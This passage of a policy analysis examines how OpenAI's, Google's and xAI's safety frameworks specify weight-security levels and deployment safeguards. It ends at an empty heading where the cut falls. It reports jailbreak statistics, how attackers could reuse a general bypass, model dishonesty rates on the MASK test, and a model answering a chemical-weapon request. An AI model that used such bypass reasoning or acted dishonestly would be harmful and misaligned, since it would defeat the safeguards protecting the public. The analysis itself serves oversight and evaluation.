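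A safeguard clause's wording is better judged separately from its legal force. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development at a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule is worded as a demand, and Coggins and colleagues don't include it among the provisions they classify. It is unclear whether anyone can enforce it, since the Preparedness Framework is not the framework OpenAI has named under SB 53. California has sued OpenAI for allegedly developing models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. The article does not connect the suit to the framework, so it is not evidence that the framework binds OpenAI.

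The other ground for their conclusion, the chief executive's power, is stronger. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group and can reject its recommendations. The board has the formal power to reverse the leadership's decisions. Coggins and colleagues doubt the board's independence because the chief executive co-leads the safety committee, but their source is a 2024 announcement, which doesn't establish who led the committee when they wrote. Unless the board reverses the decision, the chief executive can judge a safeguard sufficient against the advisory group's advice, and OpenAI will still have followed its framework.

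## Working out what a security level requires

A developer can specify a safeguard by referring to another document, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Google does this with the five security levels for model weights in a 2024 RAND report.

The meaning of a seemingly exact phrase such as "Security Level 3" depends on how the developer refers to the report. A reader has to find out which edition the developer means, which parts of it the developer adopts, and whether the developer can depart from them.

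### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) observed that AI companies had started to publish safety frameworks without concrete security plans. RAND wanted to give companies and policymakers a shared way to connect security measures with the attackers those measures would stop.

They first sorted hacking operations into five classes by resources and skill. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. They then collected 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. In consultation with more than 30 experts, they rated how feasible each attack would be for each class. A security level, or SL, is the protection that a company needs against one class:

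| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Logs of who accesses the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a test by outside hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Limits on how many people have access; two independent layers of security |
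| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Each level's goal is to stop a class of attacker, and its benchmark lists the concrete measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for doing so. If an attack was feasible for criminal syndicates but not for weaker attackers, RAND generally put the defences against it in the SL3 benchmark. The benchmarks are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also meet those for SL1 and SL2.

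RAND offers its benchmarks as a starting point that security teams should adapt to their own systems, and warns that they "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It reports that its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed more sharply about the top two levels. At those levels, some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Two of these experts could therefore agree on SL4 as the goal and recommend completely different defences.

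Some of the wording in the goals is also vague. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but RAND doesn't say whether "likely" applies to each attack or to all the attacks a company will face. A company with a 90% chance of stopping each of 20 independent attacks has only about a 12% chance of stopping them all (0.9²⁰).

### Google adopts the goals without the benchmarks

Google says in a footnote that its security levels refer to the "security goals and principles" in RAND's report rather than to the report's benchmarks, and it quotes RAND's disclaimer in support.

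Google reads the disclaimer correctly, since RAND never offered the benchmarks as rules. But RAND was advising security teams, who, unlike outsiders, can see their own systems and adjust the benchmarks to fit them. Google could have adopted the benchmarks as a default and explained where it departed from them, which would have respected RAND's warning and still given readers something to check.

For each of its main capability thresholds, Google recommends a level and gives a reason:

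| Dangerous ability | Recommended level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable enough to steal it |
| Help with major cyberattacks | SL2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences could limit the harm, and stronger security would slow innovation |
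| Large-scale manipulation | SL2+ | The harm would develop slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Substantial acceleration of AI research | SL3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones, though the weights would be only part of what made it useful |
| Full automation of AI research teams | SL4 | Theft could be catastrophic, but the whole field must adopt this level |

The reasons are useful because they are definite enough for critics to dispute. On weapons, for instance, Google assumes that whoever steals the weights will also use them. A criminal syndicate could instead sell the stolen weights to a terrorist group, or publish them for anyone to use. Google says in the same entry that a leak could be highly damaging, but it doesn't explain why the skill of the eventual user should determine the level of security.

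Google created "Security Level 2+" by starting from RAND's SL2 and adding measures "designed to address risks from" insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Those are roughly the attackers that RAND assigns to SL3. The additions fill a gap, since RAND says its SL2 leaves out insider threats even though they are among the biggest risks at that level. However, a company can address a risk without being likely to stop it, and the new level falls somewhere between RAND's goals for SL2 and SL3 with no testable goal of its own.

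Google's additional measures "may include, for example" dedicated teams for insider risk, background checks, sandboxes for untrusted inputs, tests that simulate well-resourced attackers, and a response team available around the clock. RAND's SL2 benchmark already includes the last of these. Because every item is optional, Google could run no background checks and still say that it had reached SL2+ by other means.

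Google describes SL3 and SL4 in a footnote each. SL3 "may include" measures to stop one person from acting alone, harden infrastructure and prevent data from leaving. For SL4, Google mentions isolating the weights and improving the security of data centres. An engineer could meet these aims in dozens of ways, some much weaker than others.

### The alternative to the recommended level

Google can also accept a model's risk without reaching the recommended security level. Its rules for both misuse and AI research allow further development or deployment if the security reaches that level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google says it could base this judgement on, for example, the measures already in place, security at least as good as that of other models with similar abilities or risks, or the benefits of publishing the weights outweighing the risks.

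Suppose a Google model starts to accelerate AI research substantially. Google recommends SL3 for such a model but has secured it only to SL2+. If two rivals protect similar models at SL2+, Google could decide that it has matched them and carry on. The rivals could reason the same way about Google, and all three might then stay below the level that Google calls the minimum for the field.

Comparing models with their peers makes some sense, because extra security at one company prevents less harm when thieves can already get the same ability from a less protected model. Google says that its recommendations will only work if the entire field applies them. But a second poorly protected model still gives thieves another target. Outsiders would also struggle to check the comparison, because companies publish too little about their security for anyone to rank them.

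The third ground, unlike the others, has nothing to do with RAND's levels. A company that publishes a model's weights no longer needs to protect them from theft, so Google could satisfy its security rule by deciding that the model needs no such protection. That decision might be right for a particular model, and Google would still have to judge the remaining risk of misuse acceptable before an external release.

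Because of these alternatives, an outsider who proved that Google's security fell short of SL3 would not have shown that Google broke its promise. The outsider would also need evidence that Google never judged the lower level adequate, and such evidence would normally exist only inside the company.

### How Google's wording changed

Google published version 1.0 of its framework in May 2024, version 2.0 in February 2025, version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.0 already had the footnote that excludes RAND's benchmarks. Google made several other changes between that version and the current one:

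| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level for the three misuse thresholds | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Levels for the two AI research thresholds | SL3 and SL4 | SL3 and SL4 |
| What security should prevent | Theft of weights | Theft and unauthorised modification of weights |
| Words that introduce the conditions for accepting risk | "if, for example" | "if" |
| Grounds for judging other security adequate | Comparison with other models; benefits of open release | The same, plus measures already in place |

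The most important change may be the deletion of "for example". In version 3.0 the conditions were only examples, so Google could have accepted a model's risk on grounds it had never mentioned. The conditions in version 3.1 read as a complete list, although the word "otherwise" leaves one of them very broad.

Google's only explanation for moving from SL2 to SL2+ is one line in its change log about protecting against insiders and attackers who don't work for a state. But it kept the old explanation for the weapons threshold almost word for word, including the claim that the likely users don't pose a serious threat of theft at the level of RAND's third class. That claim was an argument for staying at SL2.

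Version 3.1 also introduced a lower threshold for models that might evade basic oversight. Google recommends no security level for these models, so readers have no goal to look up. It promises only to assess whether the models' security is adequate.

### What an auditor could ask for at SL3

SL3 shows how much a developer leaves out when it adopts only the goal. If Google had adopted RAND's benchmark, an auditor could ask for evidence that:

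- at most 20 people can make copies of the weights, at most 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 100 can run their own code on them with limits on the output;
- every route from a public space to the machines passes at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints;
- at least two people approve each change to sensitive code, and nobody can bypass this rule;
- staff with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months;
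- the security team has at least two dozen members or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger;
- a well-funded outside team of elite hackers has tried to break in, with employee credentials and access to the system's design and code;
- the company has implemented NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, or an equivalent.

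The auditor could check most of these points by counting people, reading logs or walking through a building. A company with 4,000 employees would need a security team of 200. RAND gives other figures as examples, including deadlines for installing critical updates of two days on personal devices and seven days on production systems, and hourly sweeps of the premises for intruders.

With only the goal to go on, the auditor can ask only whether the system is likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. If 300 people could copy the weights, the auditor could say that this seemed dangerous, but couldn't conclude from the number alone that Google had broken its promise. Google might reply that it monitors all 300 closely enough that none could get away with a theft. RAND's experts would be split on that reply, since some insisted that weights can't be secure unless only a few dozen people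 have access, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

A test attack would be the best evidence of whether Google has reached the goal. If outside hackers with an ordinary employee's credentials and a criminal group's budget copied the weights in a week, Google could hardly claim to have reached it. A failed attack would prove less, because the hackers might have missed a weakness that others would find. Google says its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which hired hackers look for ways in. But it doesn't specify how often the tests happen, how capable the hackers are or what result would count as a failure.

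Even the benchmark would leave some disputes unresolved. RAND lists several ways to let researchers use the weights without copying them. One is to let them run any code on a secure server that limits its total output, for instance to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, or less than 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those 50 accounts could extract 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the first limit.

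RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the data, or 100 gigabytes for the same model, because a partial or less precise copy might work well enough. One dishonest researcher with a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte would need more than eight years to take that much, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. Controlling every account would be very difficult, so the quota may still be sensible. But a developer that adopted this benchmark would have to specify whether the limit applied to each account or to all of them together.

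The benchmark also covers only part of what Google wants to protect against. RAND designed its levels to prevent the theft of weights and explicitly excluded tampering, whereas Google now promises security against unauthorised modification too. Some measures help with both, such as regularly comparing the software in use with a trusted copy.

A related gap affects Google's threshold for accelerating AI research. Google expects the acceleration to come from models combined with the company's workflows, and cites this as a reason against more expensive security for the weights. If that is right, the workflows are also worth stealing, but Google mentions security only for the weights in its condition for accepting the risk.

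### OpenAI lists practices but no attacker

OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes security for models at its High threshold in its own words and doesn't tie it to a class of attacker. The appendix covers six areas:

- modelling threats, and reviewing those models regularly;
- several layers of defence, including encryption and separate networks;
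- access only for people who need it, with multi-factor authentication;
- secure software development, and checks on suppliers;
- continuous monitoring, with staff on call at all hours;
- regular audits by third parties, with a public summary.

OpenAI introduces this list with "We will require the following practices", which is firmer than Google's "may include". But the whole appendix is labelled "illustrative", which makes it less clear how firm the requirement is. The more natural reading is that the specific sentence about security overrides the general label, because "will require" would otherwise mean nothing, though a lawyer for OpenAI could argue the opposite.

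An auditor could easily check whether OpenAI has staff on call at night or uses multi-factor authentication, but would find it much harder to say how strong the whole system must be. For instance, OpenAI promises to "embrace Zero Trust principles", an approach in which a system checks every request for access, even from inside the company's network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA describes four stages of this approach, and RAND puts a different stage in each benchmark from SL1 to SL4. OpenAI doesn't mention a stage, so its promise could refer to security that stops only amateurs or security that can resist state-sponsored hackers.

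A reader can't assign OpenAI's High standard as a whole to a RAND level from the text alone, because the safeguards it lists appear in RAND's benchmarks for different levels. Multi-factor authentication is in the SL1 benchmark, staff on call around the clock in SL2, and approval of sensitive changes by more than one person in SL3. OpenAI also lists defences against "internal adversaries", which suggests something like SL3, but it sets no limits on how many people can access the weights.

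Google gives an idea of which attackers it wants to stop but does not commit to any particular defence, while OpenAI commits to kinds of defence without saying which attackers they would stop.

### General security standards

OpenAI also says that its practices "align with" four established frameworks. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls. NIST SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of controls for US government systems, and FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

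These references have some value because the standards are much more detailed than anything in OpenAI's appendix, and established auditors can already check companies against them. But "align with" ties OpenAI to the standards only loosely. OpenAI doesn't promise to hold a certificate, and it doesn't specify which edition of any standard, which controls from the NIST catalogue or which of FedRAMP's several levels it means. RAND is more exact about FedRAMP, and includes compliance with its "High" level in the SL4 benchmark.

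A company seeking ISO 27001 certification decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover and selects controls based on its own risk assessment. A certificate might cover the systems that hold customers' data but exclude the cluster where the company trains its next model. Readers can't judge how much weight to give a certificate without seeing its statement of scope.

Even a certificate with the right scope wouldn't show that the weights are safe from theft. General standards cover matters such as passwords, backups and staff training, which apply to banks and hospitals as much as to AI companies. They don't limit how much data a researcher can extract from a model. Standards like these are one item among dozens in RAND's benchmarks. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, along with isolated storage, hardware that limits output, and repeated tests in which the company's own staff try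 to steal the weights.

A framework's requirements can also change when the source it refers to changes. Naming an edition and a date fixes the text, though it may become outdated. If the framework refers to "current best practice" instead, the requirement changes whenever the practice does, possibly without anyone noticing. Google's framework links to particular pages of RAND's report for the goals of each level, but Google expects the measures behind them to "evolve substantially". RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a US defence certification whose requirements the government was still writing in 2024, so anyone who adopted the benchmark then would have agreed to unfinished requirements.

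### Turning the levels into controls

Researchers have begun to write more detailed versions of RAND's highest security level, SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard for stopping the most capable states. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The standard is meant to stop an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

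The requirements are written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what is new. Some would be easy to audit. The systems that hold the weights must be in a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. A physical limit on bandwidth would stop anyone from sending out the weights even if every other defence failed. Where the network runs between buildings, two encryption devices from different suppliers must protect it, and each must meet a specified level of a US government standard, which an auditor could check in minutes from the devices' certificates.

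Other parts of the draft remain open. The building rules use an "applicable subset" of the US government's standards for rooms that hold top-secret material, and the subset depends on which threats a company wants to prioritise. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data designed to corrupt a model. Because they acknowledge these gaps, the draft is a better basis for a promise than a standard that only appears complete. Still, a developer that promised to "meet SL5" based on this draft would be committing to requirements that aren't yet fully specified.

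*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's approach beyond model weights to the techniques and know-how that improve AI models. A thief may be able to obtain such an insight in a conversation, so limits on data transfer would do little to protect it. The paper defines five separate levels for these insights and notes that a company might choose the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its methods. A developer that promises "SL4" should now specify what it will protect at that level.

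Like the 2024 report, this one is "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It helps a company work out what it would need to stop a given attacker, but the company decides which attackers to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could introduce most of the measures up to the third level now, without waiting for further research, while the top two levels might require government help.

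### Who would confirm the level?

RAND did not create a body to certify that a company has reached SL3, and neither Google nor OpenAI names one in its framework. The draft SL5 standard has the same weakness, because it lets the company's own chief security officer or the site manager accredit the buildings. The company also decides which of its models need SL5. A security officer may know the site better than any outsider, but works for the company that would have to pay if the building failed inspection.

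Another RAND report, on how the US government and AI developers could strengthen security, examines compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors. According to the report, such regimes need capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. RAND's benchmarks and the SL5 draft help mainly with the requirements, and improving those would not provide a way to verify or enforce compliance.

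Without a certifier, two audits of the same company at "SL3" may not be comparable. One auditor might check the company against RAND's whole list, while another might spend a week testing the network and report no serious problems. Until there are common rules, readers need to see the auditor's instructions as well as the verdict to know what was checked.

### The case for leaving the measures open

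A serious argument for Google's preference for goals is that a fixed list of defences goes out of date, whereas a promise to stop criminal syndicates requires stronger defences as the syndicates become more capable. Detailed lists can also lead a company to work on whatever the inspector will check instead of its real weaknesses.

According to RAND's report, general cybersecurity frameworks have moved away from fixed security levels because each organisation knows its own needs best. The drawback, RAND says, is that organisations "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires. That may be acceptable when a company mainly risks its own money, but less so when a theft would harm other people, because the company then decides how much danger they should bear.

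This is a good reason to let developers change their measures, but a weak reason to publish none. A developer could adopt RAND's SL3 benchmark of June 2024 as a minimum and also promise to meet the SL3 goal. It could replace a listed measure only if an outside assessor confirmed in writing that the substitute would stop the same attacks, and it would publish the number of replacements each year. An auditor could check the list from the first day, and the developer would have to add new defences to meet the goal as attackers found ways around the old ones.

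## Testing what "sufficient" deployment measures means

Developers can refer to a scale such as RAND's for security measures, but neither OpenAI nor Google refers to a comparable scale for deployment measures against misuse. Each sets its standard of adequacy in a few general words, so a reader has to check whether the rest of the framework gives those words a definite meaning.

### OpenAI's High standard

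Before OpenAI releases a model that has reached a High threshold for weapons or cyberattacks, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm associated with misuse". (OpenAI has a parallel standard for misaligned models.) In the appendix to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it can meet this standard by showing that at least one of three claims "sufficiently" addresses each plausible, known route to severe harm:

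- Robustness: users can't get dangerous help from the model, for example because it refuses and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.
- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, OpenAI will stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model won't use it to cause severe harm.

This has some substance, because OpenAI has to connect its safeguards to particular routes to harm. But it explains one "sufficiently" with another, and the monitoring claim adds an "unacceptable" scale and an "acceptable" time frame. Since one claim is enough, OpenAI could release a model that is easy to jailbreak if it caught offenders quickly. That might work against a hacking campaign that takes weeks, but it would work less well against someone who wants instructions for a weapon and would still have them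 after OpenAI closed the account.

OpenAI also lists examples of evidence for each claim. Several would produce numbers, such as how often expert attackers succeed with given resources, what share of harmful requests the monitors detect, how long OpenAI takes to fix a known jailbreak, and whether a tester can open many accounts unnoticed. OpenAI doesn't say what any of these numbers should be. It promises to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard must reach, but it chooses them separately for each deployment and doesn't promise to publish them. An auditor with access could ask what the threshold was and whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

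OpenAI then compiles a Safeguards Report, which should cover the routes to harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, the residual risk and any notable limitations. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, request more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes. The company's leadership makes the final decision. An auditor could confirm that the report exists and covers these subjects, but couldn't show that the group had reached the wrong verdict, because no published rule specifies which verdict should follow from the evidence.

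OpenAI leaves other parts of the review optional. It will arrange outside testing of its safeguards if it thinks a deployment warrants it and good testers are available. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording is weaker than the framework's, which makes the group responsible for assessing the protections.

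OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders could easily check for the announcement. However, the advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions, and OpenAI doesn't promise an announcement when that factor affects a decision.

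### The criticism and OpenAI's reasons

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, calls the High standard "super vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He points out that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right requirement for any dangerous ability, so the phrase doesn't specify what this level in particular requires. He thinks OpenAI's suggested safeguards against misuse are reasonable, but he can't find any requirement for how confident OpenAI must be that they work. Under this wording, a company could claim robustness whether it hired experts to attack its safeguards for an afternoon or for six months.

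Stein-Perlman also questions one kind of evidence on OpenAI's list, the number of jailbreaks found in past deployments. If a single skilled team could cause a catastrophe, a low number is weak evidence about whether such a team could jailbreak the next model. The number would be more useful for harms that require a hundred teams to misuse the model.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not being more specific. Many of the techniques need further research, and its examples are not "a definitive checklist" because the right safeguards vary from one launch to another.

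OpenAI's history provides a better argument for caution. Under the previous version of its framework, it planned to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched on. This test was more definite, but OpenAI now calls the approach "flawed", and Stein-Perlman agrees. Safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question, so a protected model can do well on such a test even if a jailbreak easily defeats its safeguards. OpenAI was right to drop a misleading test, but that doesn't explain why it can't publish the efficacy thresholds it now sets for each release, at least afterwards. It already promises to release some information about the safeguards on models above a High threshold, with redactions where necessary.

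### Google's process

Google openly chooses a procedure over a fixed level of protection for deployment measures, on the ground that developers have to adjust them repeatedly and fit them to each kind of danger. Version 3.1 of its framework requires the following steps for external release once a model reaches a misuse threshold:

| Step | What an outsider with access to the records could confirm | What depends on judgement |
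|---|---|---|
| Develop safeguards | Which safeguards Google built | Whether it chose the right ones, since every item on its list is optional |
| Test them | Who tested them, how, and with what results | Whether the tests resembled real attacks |
| Assess the residual risk | That Google completed an assessment | How much weight each factor deserves |
| Obtain approval | That someone approved the assessment before release | Whether the risk was "acceptable" |
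| Monitor after release | Whether Google revised its assessment after an incident | Whether the incident called for a revision |

For its more serious thresholds, Google also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Google calls this an "assessable argument", but doesn't promise to let outsiders assess it. It aims to share information with governments when a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This provision doesn't apply if Google concludes that its safeguards have dealt with the risk, even though an outsider would want to check that conclusion.

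The approval has to come from "the appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't name. A reader can't tell whether this is a committee of safety specialists or the executives who want to launch the product. An auditor could confirm that approval was given but would need other documents to know whether it came from the right group.

Google may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies' public models can do. The same test result can therefore lead to different verdicts. Suppose experts need 30 hours to break Google's safeguards. Google might accept this while a competitor offers an equally dangerous model whose safeguards take three hours to break, then reject it after the competitor withdraws that model. Both decisions could rest on sensible estimates of the added risk,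 but nobody could predict either from the framework.

Google admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It also says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", which leaves room to weigh how much a safeguard would burden the company. That burden can be large. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Overhead of that size gives a company an incentive to judge a slightly higher risk acceptable.

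The middle column of the table assumes that someone outside Google sees the records. The Future of Life Institute finds that the large developers' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

### xAI's numbers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, once took a different approach. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal test about biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

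Neither number appears in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) refers to "risk tiers" that it doesn't set out, "appropriate safety margins" and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new text describes the risk assessment process in more detail, but an outsider can no longer compare a test score with a published limit.

It was easier to show that xAI had broken its old numerical limit than that OpenAI had failed to minimise a risk "sufficiently". The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025, about a week after publishing the limit of one half for MASK. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and was meant for programming, but the rule made no exception for either reason. A critic could show the breach by comparing the two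 numbers.

The December version weakened the rule by saying that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified. The MASK limit was also very lenient. Evading a question doesn't count as dishonesty, so a model can pass without usually telling the truth. An older model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14%, and evaded the question or gave some other response in 23%. AI Lab Watch also objects that lying when a user or an instruction requires it is a different problem from a model secretly pursuing its own goals. If so, MASK is precise but has little to do with the risk xAI used it for, which is losing control of a model.

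The limit of 1 in 20 was closer to the danger it was meant to control, but harder to check. xAI didn't specify whether the test included jailbreaks, and outsiders couldn't repeat it because the questions were internal. Results on other tests show how much the choice of questions matters. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes how the company wrote requests for help with serious crimes, translated them to produce thousands of queries, and used another model to judge the responses, both with and without jailbreaks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 answered at most 2% of harmful queries on the company's refusal test, even with jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent, the rate was 30%.

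The target didn't refer to either test. But if xAI had applied a 5% limit to both, the same model would have passed one easily and reached six times the limit on the other. AI Lab Watch also reports that after xAI had published rates of 0% or 1% for harmful queries, Grok 4 still complied with a direct request about making a chemical weapon, though it later began to refuse. The blog's explanation is that xAI's questions may have stated their harmful purpose too openly, making them easier to refuse than a careful attacker's.

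### What 1 in 20 permits

Suppose a model only just meets the target, answering 5% of restricted queries, and that attempts are independent, as in the earlier calculation for Meta's BioTIER target. The chance of getting at least one answer in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% after 10 attempts, 64% after 20, 92% after 50 and 99.4% after 100. An attacker who sent one query a minute would probably have an answer within 15 minutes.

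A stricter limit of 1 success in 1,000 attempts would slow the attacker down, since a 50% chance of success would then take about 693 attempts. But a program can send that many queries quickly unless the company restricts or blocks the account.

One answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. An attacker who needed ten different answers would have to make 200 attempts on average at a 5% success rate, and the roughly 190 refusals would give the company many chances to notice. If the company closed each account after the fifth refusal, the chance of getting any answer from one account would be only 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The attacker's success would depend on how easily they could open new accounts, so the answer rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the whole system is safe.

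In reality, attempts aren't independent. A jailbreak that works once may work on almost every question, and AI Lab Watch notes that a user who finds one can keep using it, however many other attacks the system resists. These three imaginary models would all have an average answer rate of 5%:

| Where the 5% comes from | Average attempts for one answer | Average attempts for ten different answers |
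|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 5% chance of success | 20 | 200 |
| 5 of 100 attack methods always work and the other 95 never do | About 17 | About 26 |
| The model always answers 5% of questions and never answers the rest | 1, or the attacker never succeeds | 10, if the model answers all ten questions; otherwise the attacker never succeeds |

For the model with five working attacks, the attacker tries each method once until one succeeds, which takes 101/6 (about 17) attempts on average, and then needs only nine more queries. If the attacker publishes the method, the next person needs only ten queries in total. For the model that always answers certain questions, the danger depends on which questions they are. The average would be the same whether they covered material from a school textbook or the hardest step in making a weapon.

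xAI's target was precise, but it could have allowed a model that anyone with a published jailbreak could use freely. OpenAI's vague standard, on the other hand, doesn't prevent it from building excellent safeguards. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests that general wording can restrain a company that takes it seriously. But outsiders still can't tell from the word "sufficiently" how much better the model had to become.

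### The case against a fixed list

One way to make the standard more definite would be to list the safeguards that every dangerous model must have. A Frontier Model Forum report on mitigations explains why this would be difficult. Every common safeguard has known weaknesses:

- Removing dangerous material from the training data can also remove knowledge that helps researchers develop vaccines, and a model may work out some of what is missing.
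- Training a model to refuse changes its behaviour but leaves its abilities in place, so further training can bring them out.
- Language models that check conversations for misuse can miss a harmful request if the attacker divides it into innocent-looking steps or spreads it across accounts.
- Probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations, are cheap and fast, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model.
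- Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases, but they are slow and need access to private conversations.

Developers therefore combine safeguards, and the best combination depends on how they release the model. A company that publishes the weights can't rely on monitoring accounts. The Forum also gives the example of a company that lets verified medical researchers use a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. A rule that the model must always refuse such questions would prevent this. A list of deployment measures would also go out of date, like a list of security measures.

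The Forum represents developers, who benefit from flexible rules, but it is candid in its report about the weaknesses of the tools they use. It argues well against requiring particular safeguards, but that argument doesn't apply to requiring a particular result. A company could choose its own combination of safeguards and still have to show that the combination withstands a specified attack. The Forum describes several kinds of test that would help companies show this.

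### Measurements that a standard could include

The most useful measure may be the number of hours experts need to find a general bypass, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of dangerous questions. Unlike an average answer rate, it directly reflects the danger of a reusable jailbreak. The Forum reports that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained with written rules about permitted and forbidden content, withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find such a bypass.

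Even a long test without a bypass leaves some risk. Suppose testers find bypasses at a constant average rate and find none in *H* hours. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 3/*H* per hour. After 3,000 hours without success, the rate could still be one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand equally skilled people who each spent an hour attacking the released model would find one bypass on average. The company would still need a way to notice the bypass and fix it.

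The number of hours spent on testing means little without details of the test. A company could reach 3,000 hours by paying beginners, or by giving experts so few queries that they couldn't explore promising attacks. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the results err on the side of caution. A standard should require that level of access. It should also specify the testers' expertise and how many questions that the model should refuse a method must get it to answer to count as a general bypass.

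A monitoring standard needs to set at least a minimum recall, which is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, and a limit on false alarms, because a company could achieve perfect recall by flagging everything. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read roughly 100 conversations to find each harmful one, so the standard should also cover how quickly they must review flagged conversations.

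OpenAI could also turn some of the other tests on its list into standards just by setting a limit for each. One measures the time between discovering a jailbreak and fixing it, which shows how long attackers can exploit a known weakness. Another measures how many new accounts a banned user can open, which shows whether closing accounts achieves much.

Choosing the limits is harder than choosing the measurements. The Forum says some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate residual risk by combining test results with expert estimates of how many attackers there are and how long they would keep trying. Suppose 40 groups a year would try to misuse a model, and finding a bypass takes 100 hours. If a tenth of the groups would work that long, four would succeed each year. If better safeguards raised the time to 1,000 hours and only one of the 40 groups would work that long, one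 would succeed.

Because such estimates are uncertain, the Forum suggests varying the assumptions to see which ones change the result most. If the result depended mainly on how many groups would persist for 1,000 hours, for example, the developer would know that this estimate needed better evidence. xAI's framework gave no such reasoning for its limit of 1 in 20.

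## Judging safeguards that are left to be specified later

OpenAI's standard for its High level is vague, but readers can look it up and argue about it. OpenAI put off writing a standard for the more dangerous Critical level. This is deferred specification, in which the developer leaves the required safeguards unwritten until a model is near the threshold or has reached it. In 2026 OpenAI trained a model that reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so readers can trace what OpenAI had written at each step.

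### How to recognise a deferred safeguard

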